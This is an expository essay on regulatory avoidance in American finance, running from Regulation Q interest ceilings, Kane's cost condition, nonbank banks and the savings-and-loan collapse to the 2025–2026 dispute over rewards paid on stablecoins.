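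The last ceilings on savings interest expired in 1986, but the ban on checking interest lasted until July 2011, when its repeal by the Dodd-Frank Act took effect. By then, individuals could use NOW accounts, and large companies had arrangements such as the automated repurchase agreements that Kane described in the 1970s. The ban therefore mainly restricted small businesses with too little money to make such arrangements worthwhile. Avoidance alone probably doesn't explain the repeal. Short-term interest rates were close to zero in 2011, so banks gave up very little by accepting it.

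### Who gained and who lost

Large depositors did well throughout, first from free services and then from certificates of deposit, repurchase agreements and exemptions. Lawyers and accountants earned good fees from helping firms avoid the rules. Savers with enough money for a money market fund missed out on interest for some years, until they could move their money into one.

The smallest savers could not avoid the ceilings because they could not meet a fund's minimum investment. Kane wrote that the ceilings kept them from earning a positive return after inflation. Banks' favours to large depositors also hurt customers with small accounts, because when credit was tight, the loans promised to large depositors were unavailable to households and small businesses.

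The savings ceilings helped thrifts, as intended, by lowering their costs while market rates stayed low. When rates rose, savers withdrew their money, and because thrifts supplied most mortgages in the 1960s and early 1970s, home buyers then found credit scarce. Kane cites statistical studies suggesting that favouring thrifts at small savers' expense had virtually no long-run effect on the number of houses and at best a small short-run effect. Removing the ceilings also did harm, because banks and thrifts had to pay more for their money. Thrifts with old mortgages at low fixed rates could not easily afford this, which contributed to the savings-and-loan collapse of the 1980s.

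Checking accounts that paid no interest fell from 41.1 percent of the main liabilities of banks and thrifts in 1959 to 10.5 percent in 1983.

### The ban on stablecoin interest

Congress imposed a new ban on interest in July 2025, this time on stablecoin issuers. A stablecoin is a digital token that people hold and transfer on a blockchain, a shared electronic record of who owns what. The issuer tries to keep the token's value steady, usually at one dollar, by promising to redeem it for that amount and backing it with bank deposits and Treasury securities. The Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act, or GENIUS Act, bars licensed issuers from paying holders interest or yield "solely in connection with the holding, use, or retention" of a coin.

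The assets backing a stablecoin still earn interest, and the issuer can pass some of it to customers indirectly. Suppose a customer holds $1,000 in stablecoins on an exchange, a platform where people trade and store digital assets, and the issuer earns 4 percent on Treasury bills, or $40 a year. The issuer may not pay the customer interest, but it can agree to share its income with the exchange. It sends the exchange $38, and the exchange keeps $3 and pays the customer a "reward" of $35, or 3.5 percent.

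Coinbase, a large American exchange, offers up to that rate on USDC, a stablecoin from Circle. AP's *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards, say federal bank regulators* compares this with an average of 0.38 percent on ordinary savings accounts, or $3.80 on the same $1,000. Coinbase took in $1.35 billion from stablecoins in 2025, around a fifth of its net revenue, as CVJ.CH reported in *Krypto-Branche knickt ein*.

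Banks argue that the rewards are interest under another name and defeat the purpose of the act. They say that savers will move their deposits to exchanges, leaving banks with less to lend, and that in the worst case some banks could fail. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation and usually opposes the banks, agrees with them here because the exchanges offer a bank-like product without deposit insurance or other banking protections. The exchanges reply that the act restricts only issuers. Coinbase's policy chief, Faryar Shirzad, said that much of the debate rested on "imagined risks, not real evidence".

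The banks' claim about lending needs more evidence than they have given. When a saver buys a stablecoin and the issuer buys a Treasury bill, the seller of the bill receives the money and will probably put it in a bank. Deposits then move between banks and cost them more, but total deposits need not fall by the amount savers withdrew. A small bank that loses cheap local deposits could still have to lend less, even if another bank gains them. The ceilings of the 1970s were also meant to protect a particular kind of lending, but they did little for it.

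Under both Regulation Q and the stablecoin ban, firms outside the rules pay savers a market return on uninsured money. But Regulation Q limited banks and thrifts, which eventually wanted it repealed because they were losing deposits to money-market funds. The stablecoin ban leaves banks free to pay whatever interest they like, so they have good reason to want it extended to their rivals. A bank that fears losing deposits to an exchange can also raise its own rate, which it could not lawfully do in 1979.

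It is also less clear that the rewards count as avoidance. Money-market funds grew because savers wanted to escape the ceilings, whereas Coinbase was already paying rewards before the stablecoin ban could take effect. Whether the rewards defeat the purpose of the act depends on what Congress intended. The bankers say Congress clearly meant to protect local lending. But the ban names issuers and does not mention exchanges, and the Senate spent much of the following year arguing about whether to add them.

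### The rule of October 2026

The OCC, which regulates national banks and will also supervise many stablecoin issuers, first proposed to treat some rewards as forbidden. Under its March draft, *Implementing the Guiding and Establishing National Innovation for U.S. Stablecoins Act* (2026), the agency would have presumed a violation if the issuer had agreed to pay interest or yield to an affiliate or a "related third party", and that firm had agreed to pay interest or yield to people for holding the coin. A related third party was a firm that paid holders on the issuer's behalf or whose brand the coin carried. The issuer could rebut the presumption with written evidence. Shops could still independently offer discounts to customers who paid in stablecoins. The law firm Manatt, in *OCC Issues First Substantive Rulemaking Under the Genius Act*, read the draft as aimed at Coinbase's arrangement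 with Circle and a similar one between PayPal and the issuer Paxos.

The OCC admitted in the same draft that it could not list "all, or even most" of the arrangements that issuers might devise. It was also wary of a bare prohibition, which would leave honest firms unsure what was allowed. The presumption was a compromise between a list and a bare prohibition, but the agency dropped it from the final rule of October 21, 2026. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* reports that the agency dropped it because it might cover both too much and too little. For example, it could catch an issuer that shared revenue for ordinary commercial reasons and miss one that paid an exchange a flat marketing fee, which the exchange then spent on rewards. An official also told reporters that the market was too young for such a presumption, according to The Block's *First out the gate* (2026).

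Issuers still may not pay interest themselves. The OCC will examine their dealings with exchanges case by case. It declined to define "interest" or "yield" or to list any arrangements as safe, as the law firm Jones Day noted in *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Framework Under The GENIUS Act* (2026). It also kept its power under the act to move against "evasion", which here includes schemes Kane would have called avoidance. The OCC can in principle challenge an arrangement it has never described in a rule, whereas the Federal Reserve of the 1960s usually had to redefine each new instrument before it could apply the ceiling. The issuer can contest the OCC's challenge in court.

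Both industries responded the same day. The head of the American Bankers Association called waiting for deposits to leave before acting "the wrong approach". The Blockchain Association, which represents crypto companies, said the change brought the rule closer to the text of the act. The Block's *American Bankers Association accuses OCC of undermining Congress* (2026) reports both statements.

Congress has not settled the matter either. In January 2026 Coinbase withdrew its support for the CLARITY Act, a broader bill on digital assets, and a Senate committee postponed work on it. On May 1 two senators, one from each party, published a compromise, which Coinbase accepted. It would have banned rewards equivalent to interest on a bank deposit but allowed rewards for using a platform, for example by trading on it. This ban would have invited new avoidance, since an exchange could have asked customers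 to make one small payment a month and called the interest a reward for activity, unless regulators ruled that out. But the bill failed to advance in the Senate on September 15, as PYMNTS reported in *Crypto Lost Its Clarity. Here's How Industry and Government Are Rebuilding* (2026).

As of late November 2026, exchanges could still pay rewards. The ban on issuers and the OCC's rule both take effect on January 18, 2027. Other agencies must write rules for the issuers they supervise, and by November 19 the FDIC and the Treasury had sent theirs to the White House for final approval, as Keely reported in *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK* (2026). Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen expected that what the ban allows would remain unclear until the courts ruled on it. They added that the winner of the 2028 presidential election could appoint a Comptroller with a different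 view of what counts as evasion.

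## When avoidance pays, and how firms choose their regulator

A firm avoids a rule only when it expects to gain more than it spends on avoiding it. Kane (1984), in *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition*, formalized this condition for rules that forbid one firm to sell two kinds of product, such as the American laws that kept banks out of insurance and most of the securities business.

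### Kane's condition

Let X₁ be the amount sold of one product, say bank deposits, and X₂ the amount sold of another, say insurance. In slightly simplified notation, the condition uses these costs:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C(X₁, X₂) | The cost to one firm of producing both amounts together |
| C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂) | The cost of producing the same amounts in two separate, specialised firms |
| A | The avoidance cost, which is the extra cost of getting round the rule completely by the cheapest method known at the time |

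Economies of scope exist when producing two products together costs less than producing them separately, so that C(X₁, X₂) < C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂). Kane expected them in finance because the same computers, communication lines and branches can serve depositors, borrowers, investors and insurance buyers.

If firms obey the rule, the two products cost C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂). If one firm gets round the rule, perhaps by selling the forbidden product through a subsidiary, they cost C(X₁, X₂) + A. The rule therefore fails when

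C(X₁, X₂) + A < C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂).

Subtracting C(X₁, X₂) from both sides gives a simpler version: the rule fails when A is less than the saving from joint production.

Kane illustrated this with an innovation that makes both joint production and avoidance cheaper:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Joint production | 8 | 7 |
| Avoidance | 3 | 2 |
| Joint production plus avoidance | 11 | 9 |
| Separate production | 10 | 10 |
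| Saving from joint production | 2 | 3 |
| Does the rule hold? | Yes | No |

Before the innovation, avoiding the rule would cost a firm 3 and save it 2, so the firm obeys. Afterwards, avoidance costs 2 and saves 3, so the rule no longer works even though the regulator has changed nothing.

Kane measured the social cost of such a rule as its administrative cost, which he set at 3, plus the avoidance cost or the forgone saving, whichever is smaller, because firms choose the cheaper course. Before the innovation, firms give up a saving of 2, and afterwards they spend 2 on avoidance, so the social cost is 5 in both cases.

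The total stays the same despite a real loss because the measure leaves out the rule's benefits. Suppose that keeping the two businesses apart is worth 6 to society, for example because fewer banks fail. The rule then yields a net benefit of 1 before the innovation and a net loss of 5 after it, since society still bears the rule's costs although the businesses are no longer separate. Kane's later chapter, *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, did subtract some benefits, but only the income that a rule shifts towards the firms it shelters from competition.

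Kane's innovation arrives all at once. If the cost of avoidance falls gradually instead, a rule can work for a while and then fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that the saving from joint production stays at 2, while the avoidance cost starts at 3 and falls by a fifth each year. The cost is 2.4 after one year, so the rule still holds, but it drops to 1.92 after two years and the rule fails. To prevent this, the regulator has to add at least 0.08 to the cost of avoidance in the second year, for instance by outlawing the cheapest method, and about 0.46 by the third. The computing costs whose decline helped money-market funds to grow fell faster than a fifth a year.

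Some costs of avoiding a rule, such as legal advice, are about the same for large and small firms, while the savings grow with the volume of business. Large firms should therefore be the first to avoid a rule, and a regulator who sees only a few of them doing so may underestimate how many others will follow.

The condition is a sound account of a firm's choice, but Kane had weaker evidence that economies of scope were large. He relied on current events and on what he called a "conjectural reading" of data on bank costs. Firms that sold many products were also usually big, which made it hard to tell whether they gained from variety or from size. Some of the apparent saving was a cost shifted to others, because a securities firm that bought an insured bank also gained some protection from deposit insurance.

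### Structural arbitrage

A firm can also avoid a rule by changing its legal form. Kane called this structural arbitrage, meaning changes in organisational form that reduce a firm's taxes and regulatory burdens. Holding companies that owned several banks instead of branches were an early example.

In 1984 the founders of a deposit-taking institution could charter it as a commercial bank, a savings-and-loan association or a savings bank. The federal government and all 50 states chartered the first two types, but only the federal government and 17 states chartered savings banks. Founders who could locate anywhere therefore had as many as 120 regulatory "micro-climates" to choose from (2 × 51 + 18). Founders tied to one state had five or six, depending on whether that state chartered savings banks.

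Firms could choose their structure as well as their charter. Some institutions could choose between stockholder ownership and mutual ownership, which has no outside stockholders. Stockholders could put a holding company between themselves and the bank, and the bank could move a line of business into a subsidiary under different rules. A company that owned a single savings-and-loan association was exempt from federal supervision as a holding company, but lost the exemption if it bought another.

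Kane (1991) explained in *Regulatory Competition and the "Generic" Financial-Services Firm* that each regulator offers a mixture of burdens and benefits. Strict supervision costs a bank money but may make customers trust the bank more. A firm therefore looks for the regulator with the best combination, which may not be the weakest one, and compares the gain from switching with the cost. If a new charter would save a bank $500,000 a year and conversion costs $2 million, the switch pays for itself in four years, or in two if better technology halves the conversion cost. A credible threat to switch can also persuade the bank's current regulator to relax a rule, so the bank may not have to move.

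### Nonbank banks

The largest American test of structural arbitrage in the 1980s was the nonbank bank, an institution that could hold a bank charter and have federal deposit insurance without being a bank under the Bank Holding Company Act. The 1970 amendments, which extended the act to companies with a single bank, also narrowed its definition of a bank to institutions that both accepted deposits customers had a legal right to withdraw on demand and made commercial loans (loans to businesses). If an institution did only one of these, its owner escaped the Federal Reserve's supervision, the limits on other businesses and the limits on owning banks in several states.

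Congress added the condition about commercial loans with one firm in mind, according to *That Which We Call a Bank* (Omarova and Tahyar, 2011), a history of the act. The Boston Safe Deposit and Trust Company mainly managed other people's property, and its parent asked for an exemption. The Federal Reserve agreed, expecting that the change would probably affect only that firm. A company did lobby for the wording, as Kane's later account of loopholes would suggest, but nobody seems to have foreseen its main use.

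Few companies used the gap in the 1970s. In the 1980s, interest rates, competition and new technology made it more attractive, and Sears, J.C. Penney, Merrill Lynch and Gulf & Western all acquired nonbank banks. Gulf & Western used its bank for credit cards and consumer loans. Deposits at Sears's bank grew from $27 million to $1.05 billion within a year. By 1987 there were more than 200 nonbank banks, and over 200 further applications were pending. The gap had been open since 1970, so its discovery alone cannot explain the rush. This fits Kane's condition well, because the text of the law stayed the same while the gain from avoiding it rose. Most nonbank banks gave up commercial lending, which mattered very little to a retailer such as Sears if it only wanted to serve consumers.

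Companies also used nonbank banks to cross state lines. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Dimension Financial Corporation, a unit of a Kansas savings-and-loan association, applied to open 31 such banks in 25 states. Bank holding companies did the same. GAO (1986), Congress's audit office, reported that the Federal Reserve felt "constrained" to let a New York company's Florida subsidiary take demand deposits and make consumer loans.

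The regulators disagreed about whether this was a problem. In 1983, Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, repeatedly asked Congress for a temporary ban on such acquisitions. The Comptroller of the Currency suspended applications for new national banks from securities firms and other nonbanking businesses, but kept processing pending ones and let such firms buy existing national banks. The FDIC encouraged the banks it supervised to enter the securities business. Congress heard conflicting advice from regulators and trade associations and did nothing.

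On December 14, 1983, the Federal Reserve acted alone and redefined both parts of the test. "Demand deposits" would include NOW accounts, the thrifts' savings accounts with check-like orders. "Commercial loans" would include purchases of certificates of deposit and of commercial paper, short-term company debt sold on the open market. Most owners of nonbank banks would have two years to sell them or register as bank holding companies, unless they narrowed the bank's business further. The new definitions covered existing firms, although regulators customarily exempted arrangements made under old rules. At the same time, the Federal Reserve gave ordinary bank holding companies five new powers, including trading in government securities.

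Kane doubted that the Federal Reserve expected to win. He reasoned that Volcker would not have let the problem grow for so long if the Fed had been confident of its authority. He read the move as a way to force Congress and the courts to decide. Even an uncertain rule could discourage new entrants in the meantime, since a firm that might have to sell its bank in two years has less reason to buy one.

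The courts rejected the new definitions. The Supreme Court's decision of January 22, 1986 (reproduced by FindLaw) was unanimous among the justices who took part. Banks almost always let customers withdraw from NOW accounts at once, but they kept the right to demand notice. The Court held that this usual practice did not give customers a "legal right" to withdraw. It also held that a commercial loan, in ordinary use, was a loan negotiated directly with a business, and noted that the Federal Reserve had used the term that way in the 1970s. The Justice Department had also opposed the broader definition, calling it inconsistent with the statute's plain language in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Affirmance* (1985).

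The Federal Reserve had also relied on its power to prevent "evasions" of the act. The Court ruled that this power let the Fed enforce the act within the limits Congress had set, but not extend those limits. The OCC could face a similar argument if it uses its own anti-evasion power to challenge stablecoin rewards that the GENIUS Act does not clearly cover.

Congress closed the gap with the Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987, which it passed mainly to rescue the insurance fund for savings-and-loan associations. Any institution the FDIC insured now counted as a bank, whatever deposits it took or loans it made. But the law exempted several kinds of institution, including industrial loan companies, which were state-chartered lenders that originally served factory workers. They could take insured deposits without being treated as banks as long as they took no demand deposits, and NOW accounts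 still did not count as demand deposits.

General Motors acquired an industrial loan company in 1988, and securities firms later moved customers' cash into insured accounts at industrial loan companies they owned. The industry's assets rose from $4.2 billion in 1987 to $270.3 billion in 2007. Merrill Lynch's company alone had $78.1 billion. This looks like Kane's cycle starting again, but the second gap in the rules was narrower than the first because only a few states could charter exempt companies. By 2010 the industry held about 1 percent of insured institutions' assets, partly because some large industrial loan companies had become ordinary banks during the financial crisis.

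### Competition among regulators

When firms can choose their regulator, regulators have a reason to attract them. Delaware and South Dakota gave out-of-state bank companies new freedom in credit cards and insurance, hoping for jobs and tax revenue. Kane considered it a grave error to call this a "competition in laxity", as many people do, in which each regulator weakens its rules to keep firms from leaving.

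He argued that when several regulators work on the same problem, they try different solutions, and experience shows which work best. With only one regulator, everybody would have to live with its mistakes. Firms leave a regulator that keeps outdated rules, and it loses territory and budget until it adapts. Competition also restrains the urge to over-regulate after a crisis. He thought that overlapping agencies look wasteful in the short run but produce better-adapted rules in the long run.

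Kane himself stated an important exception to his argument. In 1984 the federal insurers charged the same basic premium, a twelfth of 1 percent of deposits, however much risk a bank took. A bank with $120 million of deposits owed $100,000 a year before any rebate. A regulator could therefore please a bank by allowing it to take more risk and leave the insurers to bear that risk. He wrote that regulators competing for territory were "vastly increasing" the insurers' exposure in this way, while political pressure kept the insurers from controlling it.

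A simple example shows why the price of insurance matters. Suppose a strict regulator's rules cost a bank $5 million a year and leave the insurer with expected losses of $1 million. Under a lax regulator, the rules cost the bank only $2 million, but the insurer's expected losses are $6 million.

| | Strict regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rules to the bank | $5 million | $2 million |
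| Expected loss to the insurer | $1 million | $6 million |
| Total | $6 million | $8 million |

With a flat premium, the bank chooses the lax regulator and saves $3 million, although the total cost is $2 million higher. If the premium matched the expected loss, the bank would pay the full cost and choose the strict regulator. Competition would then work as Kane hoped. Premiums now vary with risk, although Kane thought government agencies were slow to recognise new risks.

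By 1991 he accepted that regulators could compete by being lax when they could pass the costs to taxpayers unnoticed. He used the example of Australia, where the less effective state regulators lost business to federal ones during the 1980s, as his theory predicted, but this did not prevent losses. After the Farrow group of building societies failed in the state of Victoria in 1990, drivers paid for much of the damage through a higher petrol tax.

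Two economists who commented on Kane's chapter were more sceptical. Franklin Edwards pointed out that regulators often hope for jobs in the industry they supervise, so it was unclear why competition would reward them for serving the public. He also cited the recent collapse of Ohio's deposit insurance scheme, the kind of alternative to federal insurance that Kane seemed to favour. John Kareken objected that Kane's advice, that entry and exit should cost as little as a stable system allows, did not help economists, who had spent years trying to work out which rules met that description. Both criticisms have merit. Kane showed that competition can improve rules when those who choose them bear the costs, but he had less to say about how to make them bear those costs when agencies were already competing.

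### Three kinds of gap

In his 2012 paper on shadowy banking, Kane sorted the openings that firms use into three kinds:

- A statutory gap exists when no law covers the product or the type of firm.
- A procedural gap exists when a firm designs its business to fall outside what supervisors actually examine and control.
- Other gaps are open but unused, because exploiting them does not yet pay.

The nonbank bank was a statutory gap, and the Supreme Court confirmed that only Congress could close it. For most of the 1970s it was also an unused gap, so a gap can change category without a change in the law. The insurance group AIG illustrates a procedural gap. Its foreign subsidiaries sold guarantees against bond defaults, using contracts that state insurance regulators did not treat as insurance. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the whole group because AIG owned a thrift, but Kane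 judged that the office had neither the expertise nor the incentive to control these risks. He believed that AIG placed the business where regulators were most "overmatched". The group's structure is consistent with that view, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a firm chose a weak supervisor or just happened to have one.

A regulator can close a procedural gap by changing what it examines, but it may have to wait years for Congress to close a statutory one. Gaps that no firm has used yet are the hardest to judge, because nobody has done anything wrong and a new rule would burden firms to prevent a harm that may never occur.

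CDARS, the deposit-splitting network, relies on a gap in the law, which limits how much of a depositor's money is insured at each bank but not how many banks the depositor can use. Brokers were already using this method in 1984, before CDARS existed, when the limit was $100,000. They used software to divide fortunes into deposits of that size, and reportedly helped steer deposits to troubled banks that paid high rates.

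If wide use creates a squatter's right, as Kane concluded from CDARS, firms benefit from growing quickly before a regulator decides. The history of nonbank banks partly supports him. In 1985 the Independent Bankers Association of America, which represented small banks, urged Congress not to protect existing nonbank banks, because their owners had known the legal risk. Two years later, Congress stopped companies from creating more but let existing owners keep theirs, with significant limits on what the owners and their banks could do.

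## Why regulators respond late

Volcker asked Congress in 1983 to stop the spread of nonbank banks, and Congress acted in 1987. Kane had explained in 1981 why regulators fall behind in this way, and why faster change would put them further behind.

### The argument of 1981

Kane began by noting that banking technology and markets were changing faster, and that people were less sure how fast they would change next. Neither banks nor their regulators controlled these changes. He assumed that managers of banks and thrifts had, on average, more adaptive efficiency than managers of the agencies, meaning they adjusted to change more quickly and successfully. He concluded that firms would get round rules sooner while agencies would take longer to respond. If change became fast and uncertain enough, innovation could overwhelm the traditional forms of bank regulation.

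The avoidance lag is the time from the start of a rule until firms can effectively avoid it. The regulatory lag is the time from that point until the regulator responds effectively. Kane's claim about the avoidance lag follows easily from his condition for when avoidance is profitable, because new technology makes avoidance cheaper and therefore worthwhile sooner. His claim about the regulatory lag is harder to establish because agencies can also buy computers.

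Kane argued in 1984 that regulatory agencies are habitually slow to respond for several reasons. They do not reward their staff the way profit-making firms do. Their politically appointed heads usually have short time horizons, and political pressure can outweigh the agency's own economic interests. Government agencies also seldom close, whereas a bank that adapts badly may lose its customers or its independence. In *Regulation and Supervision* (2008), a paper on the ethics of bank supervision, Kane regretted that nobody can take over a badly run central bank as directly as a badly run firm.

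Uncertainty probably slows agencies more than firms because an agency's mistakes are harder to undo. A bank can try a new account in one city and drop it if customers dislike it. An agency usually has to write one rule for the whole country and may have to defend it in court. If interest rates might fall next year, the agency has a reason to wait, but a bank that is losing deposits this month does not.

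Kane's premise holds only on average, and many firms adapt badly. The thrifts of the 1970s kept making long fixed-rate mortgages, and hundreds of them failed after rates rose. But avoidance can spread even if most firms are slow, because the others can copy a method once one firm finds it. If each of 100 firms has an independent 2 percent chance of finding a loophole each year, the chance that at least one finds it that year is about 87 percent. An agency with a 40 percent chance of finding a remedy each year would be 20 times as likely to succeed as any single firm, but it would still usually take longer than the firms as a group. Agencies could therefore fall behind even if their staff were more capable than the bankers.

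### How much the lags matter

In a simple model of the two lags, which is not Kane's, firms take *a* years to avoid a rule and the regulator takes *r* more years to respond. Each round lasts *a* + *r* years and the rule binds for the first *a*, so it binds *a*/(*a* + *r*) of the time.

| | Avoidance lag (*a*) | Regulatory lag (*r*) | Share of time the rule binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change | 4 years | 2 years | 67% |
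| Only the agency slows down | 4 years | 3 years | 57% |
| Only the firms speed up | 1 year | 2 years | 33% |
| Both | 1 year | 3 years | 25% |

With these numbers, most of the drop comes from firms moving faster. Once firms need only a year, the agency would have to respond within six months to get back to 67 percent.

The model assumes that a rule works perfectly until firms avoid it and then does nothing, that each response fully restores it, and that the lags are constant across rounds. Avoidance usually spreads more gradually. If the rule loses its effect at a steady pace during the regulatory lag, it keeps half its effect on average, and the 25 percent in the last row becomes 62.5 percent. The model also leaves out the costs of the rule and of avoiding it. A rule that binds half the time may do more good than one that always binds, if the first is much cheaper to obey.

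### Where the time goes

A regulator has to do several things before it can respond effectively, and each can cause delay for its own reasons.

| Stage | What the regulator has to do | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | See that firms have changed what they do | Old data, accounts that hide losses |
| Diagnosing | Decide whether the change is harmful and will last | Lack of expertise, an uncertain economy |
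| Obtaining authority | Get the legal power or the money to act | Courts, Congress, rival agencies |
| Writing the rule | Draft it, consult and revise | Lobbying, legal duties to consult |
| Enforcing it | Examine firms and punish violations | Too few staff, appeals |

A firm's accounts can look sound until shortly before it fails. In June 2007 the British mortgage lender Northern Rock reported capital of roughly 2 percent of its assets, although Kane judged that it was already well on its way to insolvency. Three months later, its depositors queued to withdraw their money.

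Even when regulators see a problem, they may disagree about what it is. In the early 1980s many American officials thought the thrifts' losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Roger Mehle, a former Treasury official, argued that the thrifts received mortgage payments in cash, while much of their expense was interest credited to savers but not yet paid out.

Getting legal authority can take the longest, and other agencies may obstruct it. Kane recounts that bank and thrift regulators might have preferred to suppress money-market funds in the 1970s, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulated the funds, strongly opposed their attempts to get the legal power to do so. The Federal Reserve had already seen the problem with nonbank banks and was waiting for Congress, so more analysts would not have helped.

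Regulators can respond quickly when they already have authority. In the late 1960s, for example, the Federal Reserve quickly extended the interest ceiling to one new source of bank funds after another.

### Capacity and incentive

An agency may respond late because it lacks the staff, data, money or legal power to act sooner. It may also have all of these but respond late because its officials gain from waiting. Kane's 2008 paper makes a similar distinction, saying that supervision needs "vision" to see changes in a bank's finances, "control" to influence its managers, and incentives to use both.

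More funding can fix only some kinds of delay. An agency that cannot value complicated loans needs better data and staff who understand the loans. But if its officials would rather not find out what the loans are worth, extra staff may produce more studies without leading to action. Those officials need a reason to act, such as a duty to publish the expected losses or a law that forces early intervention.

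Short terms of office give officials a strong reason to wait. Suppose a hidden shortfall in an insurance fund has a 5 percent chance of causing a crisis each year. An official who serves two years and does nothing has about a 10 percent chance of facing a crisis in office. Over ten years the chance is about 40 percent, but most of that risk falls on the official's successors. If the official closes the insolvent firms instead, the cost becomes public immediately. In Kane's version, the yearly chance also rises as losses build up, so each successor inherits a worse problem.

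Officials can also hesitate because a response would set the firms they regulate against each other. Kane thought agencies wanted their firms to gain market share but also wanted to preserve the balance among them. In the early 1970s regulators lifted the interest ceilings on large certificates of deposit fairly readily, because this helped large banks and seemed to do little short-run harm to other deposit institutions. Kane expected a slower and weaker response when an innovation helped some of an agency's firms at the expense of others.

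One way to tell the two causes apart is to look at how officials used the powers they had. If they used them fully and asked for more, they probably lacked capacity. If they left them unused or loosened the rules, they may have lacked the incentive to act, or they may have made an honest mistake, as Mehle perhaps did about interest rates.

### The savings-and-loan collapse

The thrifts' mortgages paid fixed rates for decades, while their depositors could withdraw their money or demand more interest at any time. When rates rose, the thrifts lost large sums. Their capital, excluding goodwill and other intangible assets, fell from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. At the end of 1982, 415 insolvent thrifts with $220 billion of assets were still open.

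A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent savings and loans in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, assuming they owed 10 percent more than their tangible assets were worth. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, which insured their deposits, had reserves of $6.3 billion, so regulators could not have closed them all without money from Congress.

But regulators also made choices that a shortage of money explains less well. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated the thrift industry and ran its deposit insurer, cut the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent of insured accounts to 4 percent in 1980 and 3 percent in 1982. It gave new thrifts 20 years to reach the minimum. Founders who put in the required $2 million could build a thrift with $1.3 billion of assets by the end of its first year, with capital equal to about 0.15 percent of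 those assets.

The Board also changed the accounting rules. Suppose a healthy thrift took over a failing one that had $100,000 of deposits and a $100,000 mortgage, which was worth only $80,000 because it paid a below-market rate. The accounts showed the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill, which the buyer wrote off gradually as an expense. The buyer also counted the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over the life of the loan, usually about ten years. From July 1982 the Board let buyers spread the write-off over as long as 40 years instead of ten. If both amounts were spread evenly, the buyer would report $2,000 of income and only $500 of expense a year, adding $1,500 to its annual profits for a decade. Under the old limit, the income and expense would have cancelled out. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up 67 percent of the industry's capital as the Board measured it.

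These changes were partly a response to the insurer's lack of money, because they spared it from paying healthy thrifts the full cost of taking over failing ones. They also hid the losses. In *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess?*, Kane and Yu argued that the generous measures of capital protected top officials' reputations and careers, because the insurer did not have to record what the industry's losses would cost it.

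The industry also took part in its own supervision, since thrifts owned the twelve regional Home Loan Banks that supervised them. The examiners worked for the Board in Washington and sent their reports through layers of review, so the regional supervisors sometimes received them months late. Until 1987, examiners could not classify loans by how likely borrowers were to repay, or make a thrift set money aside promptly for losses. The Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers through 1984, when 695 thrifts were insolvent, so it avoided cases that a thrift might contest.

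Because their deposits were insured, savers had no reason to act when the Board did not. In a companion to his 1981 paper, Kane argued that federal deposit insurance, rather than the ceilings on deposit rates, had kept the industry afloat. Savers kept lending to insolvent thrifts, and many of those thrifts grew. The industry's total assets rose from $686 billion in 1982 to $1,162 billion in 1986. The Board could have limited that growth without spending anything from the insurance fund, which is the clearest sign that limited capacity was not the only reason for its delay.

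The problem was public well before Congress dealt with it. GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1986) reported that the number of insolvent thrifts had grown steadily from 1982 to 1985. The Heritage Foundation's *Confronting the Savings and Loan Industry Crisis* reported that a fifth of the industry was together losing more than $10 million a day. The thrifts' insurer was insolvent by the end of 1986. Congress let it borrow in 1987, which raised $8.2 billion. In August 1989, more than six and a half years after the end of 1982, Congress abolished the insurer and provided $50 billion for a new agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, to deal with the failed thrifts.

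Even then, regulators were slow to dispose of the thrifts they seized. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that they had seized 403 in 14 months and disposed of only 52, while the rest went on losing money. Congress had to provide more funds three times. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) warned that gaps in funding, such as the one in fiscal year 1991, could raise the final cost.

Curry and Shibut estimated in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* that the thrift failures of 1986 to 1995 cost $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion. They left out interest on the money borrowed for the cleanup because including it would count the same cost twice. The CBO estimated that not closing thrifts as soon as they became insolvent accounted for $66 billion of a total cost of $127 billion, as American Banker reported in *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study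 Says*. The gap between $152.9 billion and the $25 billion of early 1983 does not measure the cost of delay, because many of the later losses came from thrifts that were solvent in 1982.

### AIG and the Office of Thrift Supervision

The insurance group AIG had $1.06 trillion of assets when it collapsed in September 2008, and the government committed roughly $180 billion to rescuing its creditors.

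AIG's losses came partly from guaranteeing bonds against default through contracts called credit default swaps. An American insurer that sold ordinary bond insurance had to set aside reserves, confirm that the customer owned the bond, and cover missed payments as they fell due. A seller of swaps did not have to document its reserves, could sell protection to people who did not own the bond, and usually had to pay a lump sum after a default. AIG also ran into trouble by lending out securities. As its financial businesses lost money, its trading partners demanded more and more collateral, until it could not pay.

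Kane thought the Office of Thrift Supervision lacked the expertise and incentive to oversee these AIG businesses and could not see into the foreign jurisdictions where the company placed them. State insurance regulators might have objected to such concentrated risks, but they did not consider themselves responsible, and federal supervision of the group partly reassured them. This is mostly a failure of capacity, and the natural remedy is a more expert supervisor with authority over the whole firm.

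However, some of the warning signs took little expertise to notice. Kane pointed out that AIG's financial-services units had been growing less profitable for several years. He also accused the Federal Reserve and foreign agencies of ignoring the risk building up in the banks and securities firms on the other side of AIG's contracts. If larger and more expert agencies ignored that risk, one small office's lack of expertise cannot fully explain the late response. Kane acknowledged that nobody had yet established which officials knew what, and when.

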